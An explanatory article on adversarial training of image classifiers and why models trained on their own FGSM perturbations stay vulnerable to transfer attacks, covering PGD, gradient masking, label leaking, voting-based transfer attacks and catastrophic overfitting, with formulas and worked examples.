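# Diverse perturbation directions in adversarial training and robustness to transfer attacks

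## What are adversarial training and transfer attacks?

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool. An algorithm makes a small change to each training input, chosen to increase the classifier's error as much as possible, and the classifier then learns from the altered input with its correct label. Researchers study the method mainly on neural networks that classify images. It addresses a problem that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where a barely perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found such changes by maximising the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a different network trained on a different subset of the data.

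Keeping a model secret doesn't keep it safe, because an attacker who can't see inside a company's classifier can still use a transfer attack. The attacker trains their own classifier, finds a change to an image that makes that classifier mislabel it, and sends the altered image to the company's classifier. The attacker's classifier is the source model, often called a surrogate, and the company's is the target model. The change is an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is an adversarial example.

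### The perturbation budget

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the widely used CIFAR-10 dataset, has 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Researchers usually rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation, written $\delta$, is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to the image.

An attacker with no limits could swap in a different picture, so researchers fix a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$ (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make to any one number in the input. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 3% of the full range. The largest single change in $\delta$, ignoring its sign, is the $\ell_\infty$ ("l-infinity") norm of $\delta$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$. The perturbations with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ make up the $\ell_\infty$ ball, which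 is actually a cube because every number may move up or down by as much as $\epsilon$, whatever the others do. The cube has 8 corners for an input of three numbers and $2^{3072}$ for a CIFAR-10 image.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a change of only three per cent per number can matter because there are so many numbers. A linear model multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total changes by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. The effect therefore grows with $n$, even though no input changes by more than $\epsilon$. They hypothesised that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

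### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, use the same formula in their survey of the field:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

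Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the model's weights. The loss $L$ is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it doesn't. The $\max$ is the highest loss that any perturbation inside the ball can cause. $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}$ averages this worst-case loss over images and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which the training set approximates. Minimizing over $\theta$ means choosing the weights that make this average as small as possible.

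In principle, the objective already covers transfer attacks. A perturbation made using another model is in the ball if it respects the budget, so a model with low loss at the worst point in the ball also has low loss on that perturbation. But nobody can reliably compute the worst point for a neural network. In practice, an algorithm holds the weights fixed, searches for a perturbation that causes high loss on each image, and updates the weights on the result, so the model isn't trained on perturbations the search misses.

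### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the cheapest search, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It uses the gradient $\nabla_x L$, a list with one entry per input number, which measures how fast the loss rises as that number rises. FGSM treats the loss as a straight-line function around $x$. On that assumption the best use of the budget is to move every number by the full $\epsilon$, up where its gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative:

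$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

In an invented example, the input is $x = (0.50,\ 0.20,\ 0.80)$, the budget is 0.03 and the gradient of the loss is $(0.6,\ -0.1,\ 0.3)$. Its signs are plus, minus, plus, so FGSM gives $x' = (0.53,\ 0.17,\ 0.83)$. If the loss were linear, it would rise by $0.03 \times (0.6+0.1+0.3) = 0.03$. Because FGSM uses only the signs, the second number moves as far as the first, though the loss is one-sixth as sensitive to it.

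Losses of neural networks bend, so a better search takes small steps and looks again after each. This is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any number that has left the cube back to the nearest allowed value. Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point inside the cube. If that point is $(0.52,\ 0.21,\ 0.77)$ for the same three-number input, $\alpha$ is 0.02, and the gradient there is $(0.4,\ 0.2,\ 0.5)$, then all three signs are positive and the step leads to $(0.54,\ 0.23,\ 0.79)$. The first number was 0.50 in the original input and may not exceed 0.53, so the projection returns $(0.53,\ 0.23,\ 0.79)$. PGD then computes a new gradient at that point and repeats the process.

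Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model with seven such steps, each of size 2/255, within a budget of 8/255. Each perturbed batch therefore takes seven gradient computations, compared with one for FGSM, and on large datasets the extra computation has been a reason to stay with FGSM.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and runs FGSM or PGD on it directly. All other attacks are called black-box, and they fall into two kinds. A query-based attacker can't see the weights but can submit inputs and observe either the model's scores for each class or just its final decision. A transfer attacker, in the strict sense, doesn't interact with the target before submitting the finished adversarial example. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, formally define this attacker as someone who knows the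 target's architecture and training procedure and can draw data from the same distribution, but doesn't know its weights or the random choices made in training it.

FGSM and PGD both use gradients, and Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that computing a gradient requires the model's architecture and weights. An attacker who lacks these but can see the target's class scores could estimate the gradient by repeatedly querying the target with slightly changed inputs, but heavy querying is slow and easy for a defender to notice. With a source model, the attacker can compute exact gradients without risking detection, although they are gradients of the source model rather than the target.

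The linear view of models gives a fairly simple explanation for why transfer attacks still work. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, a perturbation doesn't have to match the target's gradient. It only needs to be large enough and have a positive dot product with the gradient, which means the two point at least slightly in the same direction. Models that learn the same task from similar data tend to end up with similar weights, so a perturbation that works against one will often point in a useful direction for attacking another.

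Papernot and colleagues tried this on real services. They trained a substitute for a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, using synthetic images that the hosted classifier itself labelled, and then computed perturbations on the substitute. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the results. (The attack is a hybrid: it needs queries to build the source model, and relies on transfer after that.)

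Attacks usually succeed much less often when transferred, though. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed perturbations on ResNet-50, a standard image network, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of an attack that amounts to PGD without the random start. The perturbed images fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time, another convolutional network, VGG-16, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, only 7.5% of the time. Attacks designed for transfer do much better. One called GRA fooled VGG-16 84.6% of the time and the vision transformer 46.3% of the time. A defence that withstands a plain transferred attack may therefore do so only because the attack is weak.

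### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Transfer accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a transfer attack has perturbed them. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the target model misclassifies.

Suppose a model classifies 870 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 640 correctly after an attack perturbs all 1,000. Its clean accuracy is 87%, its transfer accuracy is 64%, and the attack success rate is 36%. If the 640 images were all among the original 870, then 130 of the 360 errors existed before the attack. Some researchers exclude such errors by attacking only the images that the model originally classified correctly, which would make the success rate here 230 out of 870, or about 26%. Comparing percentages across papers therefore requires knowing which images each paper counted.

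The choice of source model moves the numbers even more. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, computing the perturbations on three different models:

| Model on which they computed the perturbations | Accuracy of the target |
|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 87.3% |
| The target itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| An independent copy with the same adversarial training | 64.2% |
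| An independent copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

Perturbations from the ordinary copy lowered the target's accuracy by just over one percentage point, while those from the adversarially trained copy lowered it by 23. A transfer accuracy therefore means little without knowing which network produced the perturbations. The target's 86.0% is still an achievement, since an ordinary network of the same design scored 0.0% against perturbations from another ordinary network.

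White-box accuracy is the lowest in the table, as expected, because the white-box attacker knows the most about the model. If accuracy is instead lower under black-box attack, the likely cause is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are useless for finding harmful perturbations that still exist. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats high white-box accuracy combined with low black-box accuracy as a warning sign. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of the nine defences they examined from one leading conference relied on masking. Adversarial training with PGD did not appear to rely on it, although training with FGSM alone can cause it.

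### Perturbation directions

Two perturbations can both use the whole budget and still push an image in quite different directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\delta_1,\delta_2)=\frac{\delta_1\cdot\delta_2}{\|\delta_1\|_2\,\|\delta_2\|_2}$$

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The denominator divides out their ordinary lengths, so only direction remains. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular, and −1 means opposite.

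In the three-number example, FGSM produced the perturbation $(0.03,\ -0.03,\ 0.03)$, and PGD had reached $(0.03,\ 0.03,\ -0.01)$ after one step. Their dot product is −0.0003 and their lengths are about 0.052 and 0.044, so the cosine is −0.13 and the angle between them is roughly 98 degrees. The two perturbations are nearly perpendicular, even though they came from the same model and image.

Real images have thousands of dimensions, and unrelated directions in such a space are nearly always close to perpendicular. For example, two random patterns of pluses and minuses over 3,072 numbers will almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. For an undefended network on ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger, Tramèr and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.13 between single-step and multi-step perturbations, which is low but well above chance.

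Harmful directions are also plentiful. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points around the same image, the resulting perturbations were nearly perpendicular to one another but raised the loss by similar amounts. Tramèr and colleagues looked for mutually perpendicular perturbations that each fooled the undefended network, and for 30% of the images they found more than 50.

For a fixed image and fixed weights, the gradient has one pattern of signs, so FGSM returns the same one of the cube's $2^{3072}$ corners every time it is run. The corner can change as training changes the weights, but each update still trains the model on only one perturbation per image.

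Extra perturbations improve adversarial training only if they are harmful to the model. Random points in the cube mostly aren't, because random noise has an expected dot product of zero with the gradient, so most of it barely changes the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues tested random noise as a defence on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a maximum perturbation of 0.25. A network with no defence misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, and FGSM training reduced that to 17.9%. Two networks trained on random noise of the same maximum size misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, so the noise had almost no effect.

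Harmful perturbations can be computed on other models. A source model's weights, and therefore its gradients, differ from the target's, so its perturbations may lie in a part of the allowed cube that the target's training didn't cover. Better coverage, meaning training examples that represent more of the cube, should close that gap. But the gap may be small, since the PGD-trained network in the table lost almost no accuracy to an ordinary model's perturbations, although it wasn't trained on any of them. It lost a great deal of accuracy to perturbations from its adversarially trained twin. These results leave open whether training on more of the allowed perturbations helps against those computed on other models.

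## Why does a model trained on its own gradient stay open to perturbations from other models?

Experiments have found that a model trained well against its own FGSM examples is still vulnerable to examples made on other models. FGSM assumes that a model's loss is linear around an image. The same assumption gives a formula for the damage a transferred perturbation does, and that formula wrongly predicts that the model should be safe from those examples too.

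### The linear account of transfer

Let $g$ be the gradient of the target model's loss at an image, and $s$ the gradient of the source model's loss at the same image. A small perturbation $\delta$ raises the target's loss by about $g\cdot\delta$. An attacker who runs FGSM on the target uses $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, and one who runs it on the source uses $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(s)$, so the two rises are

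$$\Delta L_{\text{own}}\approx\epsilon\, g\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g)=\epsilon\,\|g\|_1,\qquad \Delta L_{\text{transfer}}\approx\epsilon\, g\cdot\mathrm{sign}(s)$$

The $\ell_1$ norm $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $g$. In coordinates where the two gradients have the same sign, the transferred step gains as much as the target's own step would, and it loses that amount where the signs differ.

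In an invented example, the input has four numbers and the budget is 0.03:

| Model that supplies the gradient | Gradient | Rise in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Target | (0.5, −0.3, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.03 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.030 |
| Source A | (0.2, −0.6, −0.1, 0.3) | 0.03 × (0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.024 |
| Source B | (−0.1, −0.4, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.03 × (−0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0 |

Sources A and B each get one sign out of four wrong, so both of their perturbations have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the target's own. A's step still does 80% of the possible damage because its wrong sign is on a number that barely affects the target, while B's does none because its wrong sign is on the number that affects the target most.

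*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) derives the matching result for a budget on the perturbation's ordinary length, the $\ell_2$ norm. Under that budget, the ratio of the transferred rise to the target's own rise equals the cosine between $g$ and $s$, which the paper calls gradient alignment. The cosine is 0.71 for source A and 0.37 for source B, so B would do some damage under an $\ell_2$ budget.

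The experiments tested the idea on two tasks: telling handwritten 8s from 9s in MNIST, and detecting malicious Android apps in the DREBIN collection. For the digits, the source and target were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images, with many pairings of model types. Pairs with better-aligned gradients had more similar perturbations, and the transferred attack came closer to causing as many errors as the white-box attack. Simple, strongly regularised models (models whose training penalises large weights) were better sources on average than complex ones, and they remained good sources with only a fifth of the training data. These are older results from small models, and the neural networks had two hidden layers. The derivation applies to models of any size but assumes that the loss is close to linear.

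One of the target models, a random forest, had no gradient. It classifies an input by passing it through many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests. Perturbations computed on most of the other models still fooled it on the digits. In one tree, the deciding test was whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. So an attacker doesn't need the target to have a usable gradient if another model has one.

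Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, went beyond correlation by changing gradient alignment directly. They combined five networks into one classifier and trained it with a penalty for gradients that pointed the same way. The attacker used a separately trained group of five networks. With small residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 0.03, the penalty raised accuracy against transferred FGSM from 28.8% to 58.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. Against a multi-step attack with three times the budget and momentum, meaning that each step also follows the earlier gradients, accuracy rose only from 6.3% to 11.7%. Reducing gradient alignment can therefore weaken a transfer attack, but it helped little against the stronger attack.

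If the loss were exactly linear in the input, no perturbation inside the cube could raise it by more than $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, the increase from the target's own FGSM step. A model with a low loss on its own FGSM examples would then have a low loss on every transferred perturbation in the cube too.

### Shared adversarial directions

A transferred step can still change the label when it falls far short of that ceiling, if the target's gradient is large enough. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the range of directions that work by counting the mutually perpendicular perturbations that each fool a model on the same image.

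The method relies on a limit to how many perpendicular directions can align with the gradient. If $k$ directions are perpendicular to one another, the squares of their cosines with the gradient can't add up to more than 1. So if each direction must have a cosine of at least $\alpha$, there can be at most $1/\alpha^2$ of them. For example, 25 directions can each have a cosine of 0.2, and each then raises the loss by a fifth as much as the gradient direction would. If 25 such directions fool a model, then roughly a fifth of the available rise was enough to fool it.

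The experiments used MNIST and allowed perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 5, a large budget that could change each of the 784 pixels by 0.18 if spread evenly. Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 perpendicular perturbations per image that fooled a small fully connected source network, and 24.87 of these also fooled a deeper target network. Perturbations drawn at random from the space these directions span fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. Convolutional networks shared far fewer directions, with only 2.24 of the source's 15.18 transferring, although random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

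Chance can't account for the overlap, because a random space of $k$ dimensions out of $d$ captures only about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of the gradient's length, which for 25 out of 784 is 18% (*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, 2022). The data partly explains the overlap. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 in MNIST and pushed images of each digit towards the other class, without using any model. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. Models that separate the two digits tend to depend on this difference, so they tend to be vulnerable to perturbations in the same direction.

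They also made transfer fail by altering two central pixels so that the pair had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear classifier can't use this clue because neither pixel means anything alone, but a quadratic classifier can multiply the two, and it relied on the clue heavily. Both classifiers were still easy to fool. Ordinary gradient perturbations fooled the linear one and flipping the signs of the two pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither perturbation fooled the other model. On the unaltered digits, perturbations had transferred between these two types of model more than 60% of the time. The altered dataset is artificial, but the result shows that transfer depends on two models using the same clues and isn't inevitable just because both are easy to fool.

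In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, adversarial training did not move a model's decision boundary far enough from another model's to block transferred perturbations. They measured how far an image must move in an adversarial direction before each network changes its answer. This distance was 1.64 for the undefended source model. On average, the distance for an undefended target differed from the source's by 0.32, and the distance for an adversarially trained target differed by 0.63. Adding the larger difference to the source's distance gives 2.27, less than half the perturbation budget of 5, so the perturbation overshoots both boundaries.

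The number of shared directions also limits how much a defender can gain by training on transferred perturbations. *PubDef* (2023), which describes a defence against attacks from publicly available models, notes that training on a few attacks is enough if they all cluster in a small part of the ball of allowed perturbations. If they are scattered widely, the defence may do no better than training on white-box attacks.

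### Which adversarial examples transfer

The experiments described so far are from 2022 or earlier, and most used small models. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence and divides adversarial examples into two kinds. Some change patterns in the image that people may not notice but that help predict the label across the whole dataset. Others, which the paper calls adversarial bugs, exploit a blind spot in one set of weights.

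To tell them apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network, identical except for the random starting weights. They scored each perturbation by how much the copies' average output changed between the original image and the perturbed one. A score near 1 means the output changed as much as it would between two real images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the perturbation hardly affected the copies, so it didn't transfer. They attacked ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of PGD and kept only the attacks that succeeded. The table gives the share of these attacks that scored below 0.10 at the budgets they reported for each network.

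| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

With a tiny perturbation budget, most successful attacks on the ordinary network affected only that network. At the usual 8/255, nearly all of them also affected its copies. For the adversarially trained network, more than a third of successful attacks at 8/255 still had almost no effect on its copies, but those copies had the same adversarial training, and most of the attacks did affect them. This fits the earlier result from Mądry and colleagues, whose PGD-trained network lost much more accuracy to attacks from a similarly trained copy than to attacks from an ordinary model.

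The private examples were fragile. Crawford and colleagues designed perturbations not to transfer, then applied the small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training. The attacked network returned to the correct label for about 86% of these examples, whereas 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label under the same changes. The private examples also sat in sharp, narrow dips of the loss for the attacker's label, where a small move in almost any direction undoes the attack.

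Smoothing the loss removed many of these private examples but didn't protect the features that models share. Crawford and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, the proportion of private examples fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the perturbation needed to change the shared features averaged about 3/255 with or without the method, compared with about 13/255 for the adversarially trained network. A defender whose model becomes more robust at small budgets may therefore have fixed only weaknesses that no transfer attacker would have found.

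The scores measure transfer only between networks of the same design and training, and they are based on only four copies, a small sample of the networks that training could have produced. A vision transformer might respond quite differently to an example that affects every ResNet-50.

### The degenerate minimum

None of this yet explains how a model can resist its own perturbations better than those of strangers. Under the linear account, the model's own FGSM step is the worst case. Tramèr and colleagues, in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced the contradiction to the training objective. FGSM training replaces the highest loss in the cube with the loss at the one point where FGSM lands:

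$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L\big(\theta,\;x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\;y\big)\Big]$$

The weights $\theta$ appear twice in this formula because they determine both the loss at the perturbed point and which point FGSM picks. Training can therefore lower the loss either by making the model robust throughout the cube, as intended, or by curving the loss surface near each image so that the gradient leads FGSM to a harmless point. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome, which is a form of gradient masking, a degenerate minimum.

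Suppose only one number in an image can change, up or down by at most 0.03, and the loss is 0.50 at its original value. As the number rises, the loss dips to 0.49 within the first 0.001 and then climbs to 0.80 at the upper limit. As the number falls, the loss rises to 0.51 within the first 0.001 and then drops to 0.20 at the lower limit. The slope at the original value is negative, so FGSM moves the number all the way down, where the loss is only 0.20, and training gets no high-loss example to correct. A source model without this brief reversal near the original value has a positive slope there, so its FGSM step moves the number up and raises the target's loss to 0.80.

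Tramèr and colleagues found this pattern in two networks trained on ImageNet, Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet v2. Kurakin and colleagues had trained Inception v3 with a single-step attack and found that it resisted several single-step attacks. Multi-step attacks could still fool it, but they transferred poorly between models, so Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the network should be safe from attackers without access to it.

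The training attack was a variant of FGSM called Step-LL, which moves the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. On an ordinary Inception v3, one such step produced about 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could find, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained version. The cosine between the single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient's average size rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so it hadn't vanished, but its direction was no longer useful to an attacker.

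The next table gives the share of images each network misclassified at a perturbation budget of 16/256. The transferred perturbations come from an ordinary Inception v4.

| Target network | Clean images | Own single step | Single step from Inception v4 | Random step, then own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% |
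| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% |

When ordinary networks face single-step attacks, their own perturbations do more damage than those transferred from another model, as the linear account predicts. For adversarially trained networks, the transferred perturbations do more damage. With adversarial training, Inception v3 improved by 43 percentage points against its own perturbations but by only 7.5 against Inception v4's. The training did help against transfer, but far less than the white-box test suggested.

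A second result also suggests that training had weakened the perturbations rather than strengthened the network. Single-step perturbations computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 only 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for those computed on the ordinary Inception v3. If training had only taught the network to withstand harmful perturbations, the perturbations computed on it should still have worked on Inception v4, which had no such training.

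These error rates come from 2016 networks that are no longer representative of modern image classifiers. However, the flaw is in the training objective rather than the network design. Single-step training can also fail abruptly in the middle of a run, which is called catastrophic overfitting. PGD training is much less exposed to these problems because its later steps start outside any small wrinkle in the loss around the image. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was less accurate against its own perturbations than against its twin's, as the linear account predicts.

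### A random step as a diagnostic

The last column of the table comes from an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed to get past the wrinkles. With FGSM as its basis it is called R+FGSM, and it takes a random step before computing the gradient:

$$x'=x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z),\qquad x^{\text{adv}}=x'+(\epsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}L(\theta,x',y)\big)$$

Here $z$ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, so the first step moves every number in the input up or down by $\alpha$ at random. The gradient step then uses the rest of the budget. Tramèr and colleagues set $\alpha$ to half of $\epsilon$. Like FGSM, the attack needs one gradient computation.

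In the one-number example, the random step moves the number up or down by 0.015. Either way, the number leaves the wrinkle and lands where the slope is positive, so the second step moves it up by 0.015. If the random step went up, the number ends at the upper limit, where the loss is 0.80. If it went down, the number returns to its original value, where the loss is 0.50. Both losses are higher than the 0.20 that FGSM reached.

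On a truly linear loss the random step would be a waste. It adds nothing on average, and the gradient step has only half the budget, so R+FGSM should achieve half the rise of plain FGSM. If it does more damage than FGSM, the loss must be curved near the image. All the networks in the table show some of this, including the ordinary ones, so it's the size of the difference that gives masking away. The random step raised the error of the ordinary Inception v3 from 69.6% to 80.0%, and that of the adversarially trained one from 26.6% to 64.8%. On the latter it even beat an attack with two gradient steps, which reached 58.3%. A random first step was better than following the gradient. (The same comparison went the other way for the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, with 37.5% for the random step and 41.6% for two gradient steps.)

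The test requires access to the target's weights, so it's a tool for the defender. R+FGSM is a poor transfer attack because its random step makes perturbations less likely to fool other models, as Tramèr and colleagues found.

On MNIST, they found an exception in a convolutional network with input dropout, which deletes a random selection of pixels from each training image. After FGSM training with a budget of 0.3, the network showed no sign of masking. It misclassified 11.6% of its own FGSM examples, 11.1% of R+FGSM examples and at most 8.9% of transferred ones. When they removed the dropout layer and retrained the network, the error rates were 4.3%, 40.6% and 17.9%. They suggest that the random deletions made the training perturbations more varied. That is plausible, but dropout also changes the network in other ways, and it gave only marginal benefits when they added it to their other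 MNIST networks. They instead adopted ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the training perturbations from other, fixed models.

### Label leaking

FGSM training can also give misleadingly good results because the attack uses the correct label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described this effect, called label leaking, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2017).

A linear classifier with two classes shows how an FGSM perturbation can reveal an image's label. Suppose the classifier's score is $w\cdot x$, which is positive for class 1 and negative for class 2. To raise the loss on a class 1 image, FGSM lowers the score by adding $-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. For a class 2 image, it adds $+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Every image in a class gets the same perturbation, so a model that recognises the perturbation can identify the class without using the rest of the image.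 The linear classifier can't exploit this, but a neural network may be flexible enough to learn both the original task and this shortcut.

The sign of this problem is higher accuracy under FGSM than on clean images. If a network classifies 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly and 900 after an FGSM attack, the attack has made the images easier to classify. Such a network has learned nothing useful against transfer attacks, because another model's perturbations carry a different pattern or none.

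A simple precaution against label leaking is to compute the perturbation from the class that the model predicts instead of the correct one, as Tramèr and colleagues did on MNIST, so that the perturbation contains only what the model had already guessed. Label leaking can't explain their ImageNet results either, because Step-LL doesn't use the correct label and both adversarially trained networks made more errors under it than on clean images. Ruling out label leaking therefore doesn't rule out a degenerate minimum, so a defender needs to test for both.

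### How attackers find directions that transfer

Attackers have a similar problem with sharp wrinkles in the loss surface. The gradient at a single point of the source model reflects details specific to that model, and following it closely overfits the perturbation to it. More steps can make this worse. In *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021) computed perturbations on Inception v3 with a budget of 16 out of 255. One step of FGSM fooled Inception v3 itself 67.1% of the time and Inception v4 26.7% of the time. The multi-step version fooled Inception v3 99.9% of the time, but Inception v4 only 20.7% of the time.

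Their remedy is to consult many nearby points. The attacker makes $N$ copies of the image, adds different random noise $\eta_i$ to each, and computes the source model's gradient on every copy:

$$x^{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i}\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta_s,\,x+\eta_i,\,y)\big)\Big)$$

$\theta_s$ stands for the source model's weights. The formula adds up the signs of the gradients, so each pixel value changes by majority vote. If 21 of 30 copies have a positive gradient at some pixel and 9 have a negative one, the pixel goes up, however large the negative gradients are. A direction that depends on a small local irregularity in the loss appears in few of the copies, so it is outvoted. The result follows the broad slope of the loss, which other models are more likely to share.

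With 30 copies, the vote helped against every network that Huang and colleagues attacked. The table shows attack success rates for perturbations computed on Inception v3. The last column gives the rates against an Inception v3 that had undergone ensemble adversarial training, with perturbations computed on itself and on two fixed models.

| Attack | Inception v3 (the source) | Inception v4 | ResNet-101 | Inception v3, ensemble-trained |
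|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.1% | 26.7% | 24.4% | 10.5% |
| FGSM with voting | 87.6% | 47.0% | 42.0% | 18.3% |
| Multi-step with momentum | 100.0% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 12.5% |
| Multi-step with momentum and voting | 99.8% | 80.6% | 72.2% | 40.6% |

Voting doubled the success of the momentum attack on Inception v4 and more than tripled it on the ensemble-trained network, while the white-box result stayed almost the same. An attack can therefore become much more effective against other models with almost no change in its success on the source model. Voting also takes far more computation, since a 12-step attack needs about 360 gradient computations instead of 12. Success rose quickly up to about 30 copies and then levelled off. Very large noise weakened the attack, probably because it changes the image so much that the gradients no longer relate to the same prediction.

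Huang and colleagues also compared perturbations computed on four different source networks. For multi-step attacks, voting generally made the perturbations more similar to one another, as expected if voting removes the peculiarities of each network. For single-step FGSM, voting improved transfer but hardly changed the similarity, so greater similarity can't fully explain why voting improves transfer.

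The voting attack was most successful when it added random resizing and shifting of the image and attacked all four source networks at once, fooling three ensemble-trained networks 94.6% of the time on average. Most of that success came from the other ingredients, since the best rival attack without voting had already reached 93.5%. Voting mattered more when Inception v3 was the only source. Against the ensemble-trained network in the table, the same combination then succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 61.5% for that rival. These networks all predate 2018, so the percentages are weak evidence about current classifiers.

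## What do random starts and extra attack steps add?

The simplest ways to vary the training perturbations use only the model's own gradient. The training attack can start at a random point near the image instead of at the image itself, or take several gradient steps instead of one. Researchers adopted random starts mainly to stop single-step training from collapsing partway through a run, so most of the evidence is about that collapse and very little is about transfer attacks.

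### Catastrophic overfitting

In catastrophic overfitting, a model that has been gaining robustness under FGSM training loses nearly all of it within a few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, but the accuracy measured during training doesn't reveal this because accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. Catastrophic overfitting is an abrupt version of the degenerate minimum, in which the gradient leads FGSM to a harmless point.

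Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in detail. He trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a budget of 8/255, and in three runs the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. In one of them, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Checkpoints saved every 100 batches show what changed:

| Measure | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
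|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training perturbation and a PGD perturbation | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The cosine gave a short warning, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. A weak multi-step attack, PGD with three steps of 2/255, gave none. Accuracy under that attack rose to 86% while accuracy under ten-step PGD was collapsing.

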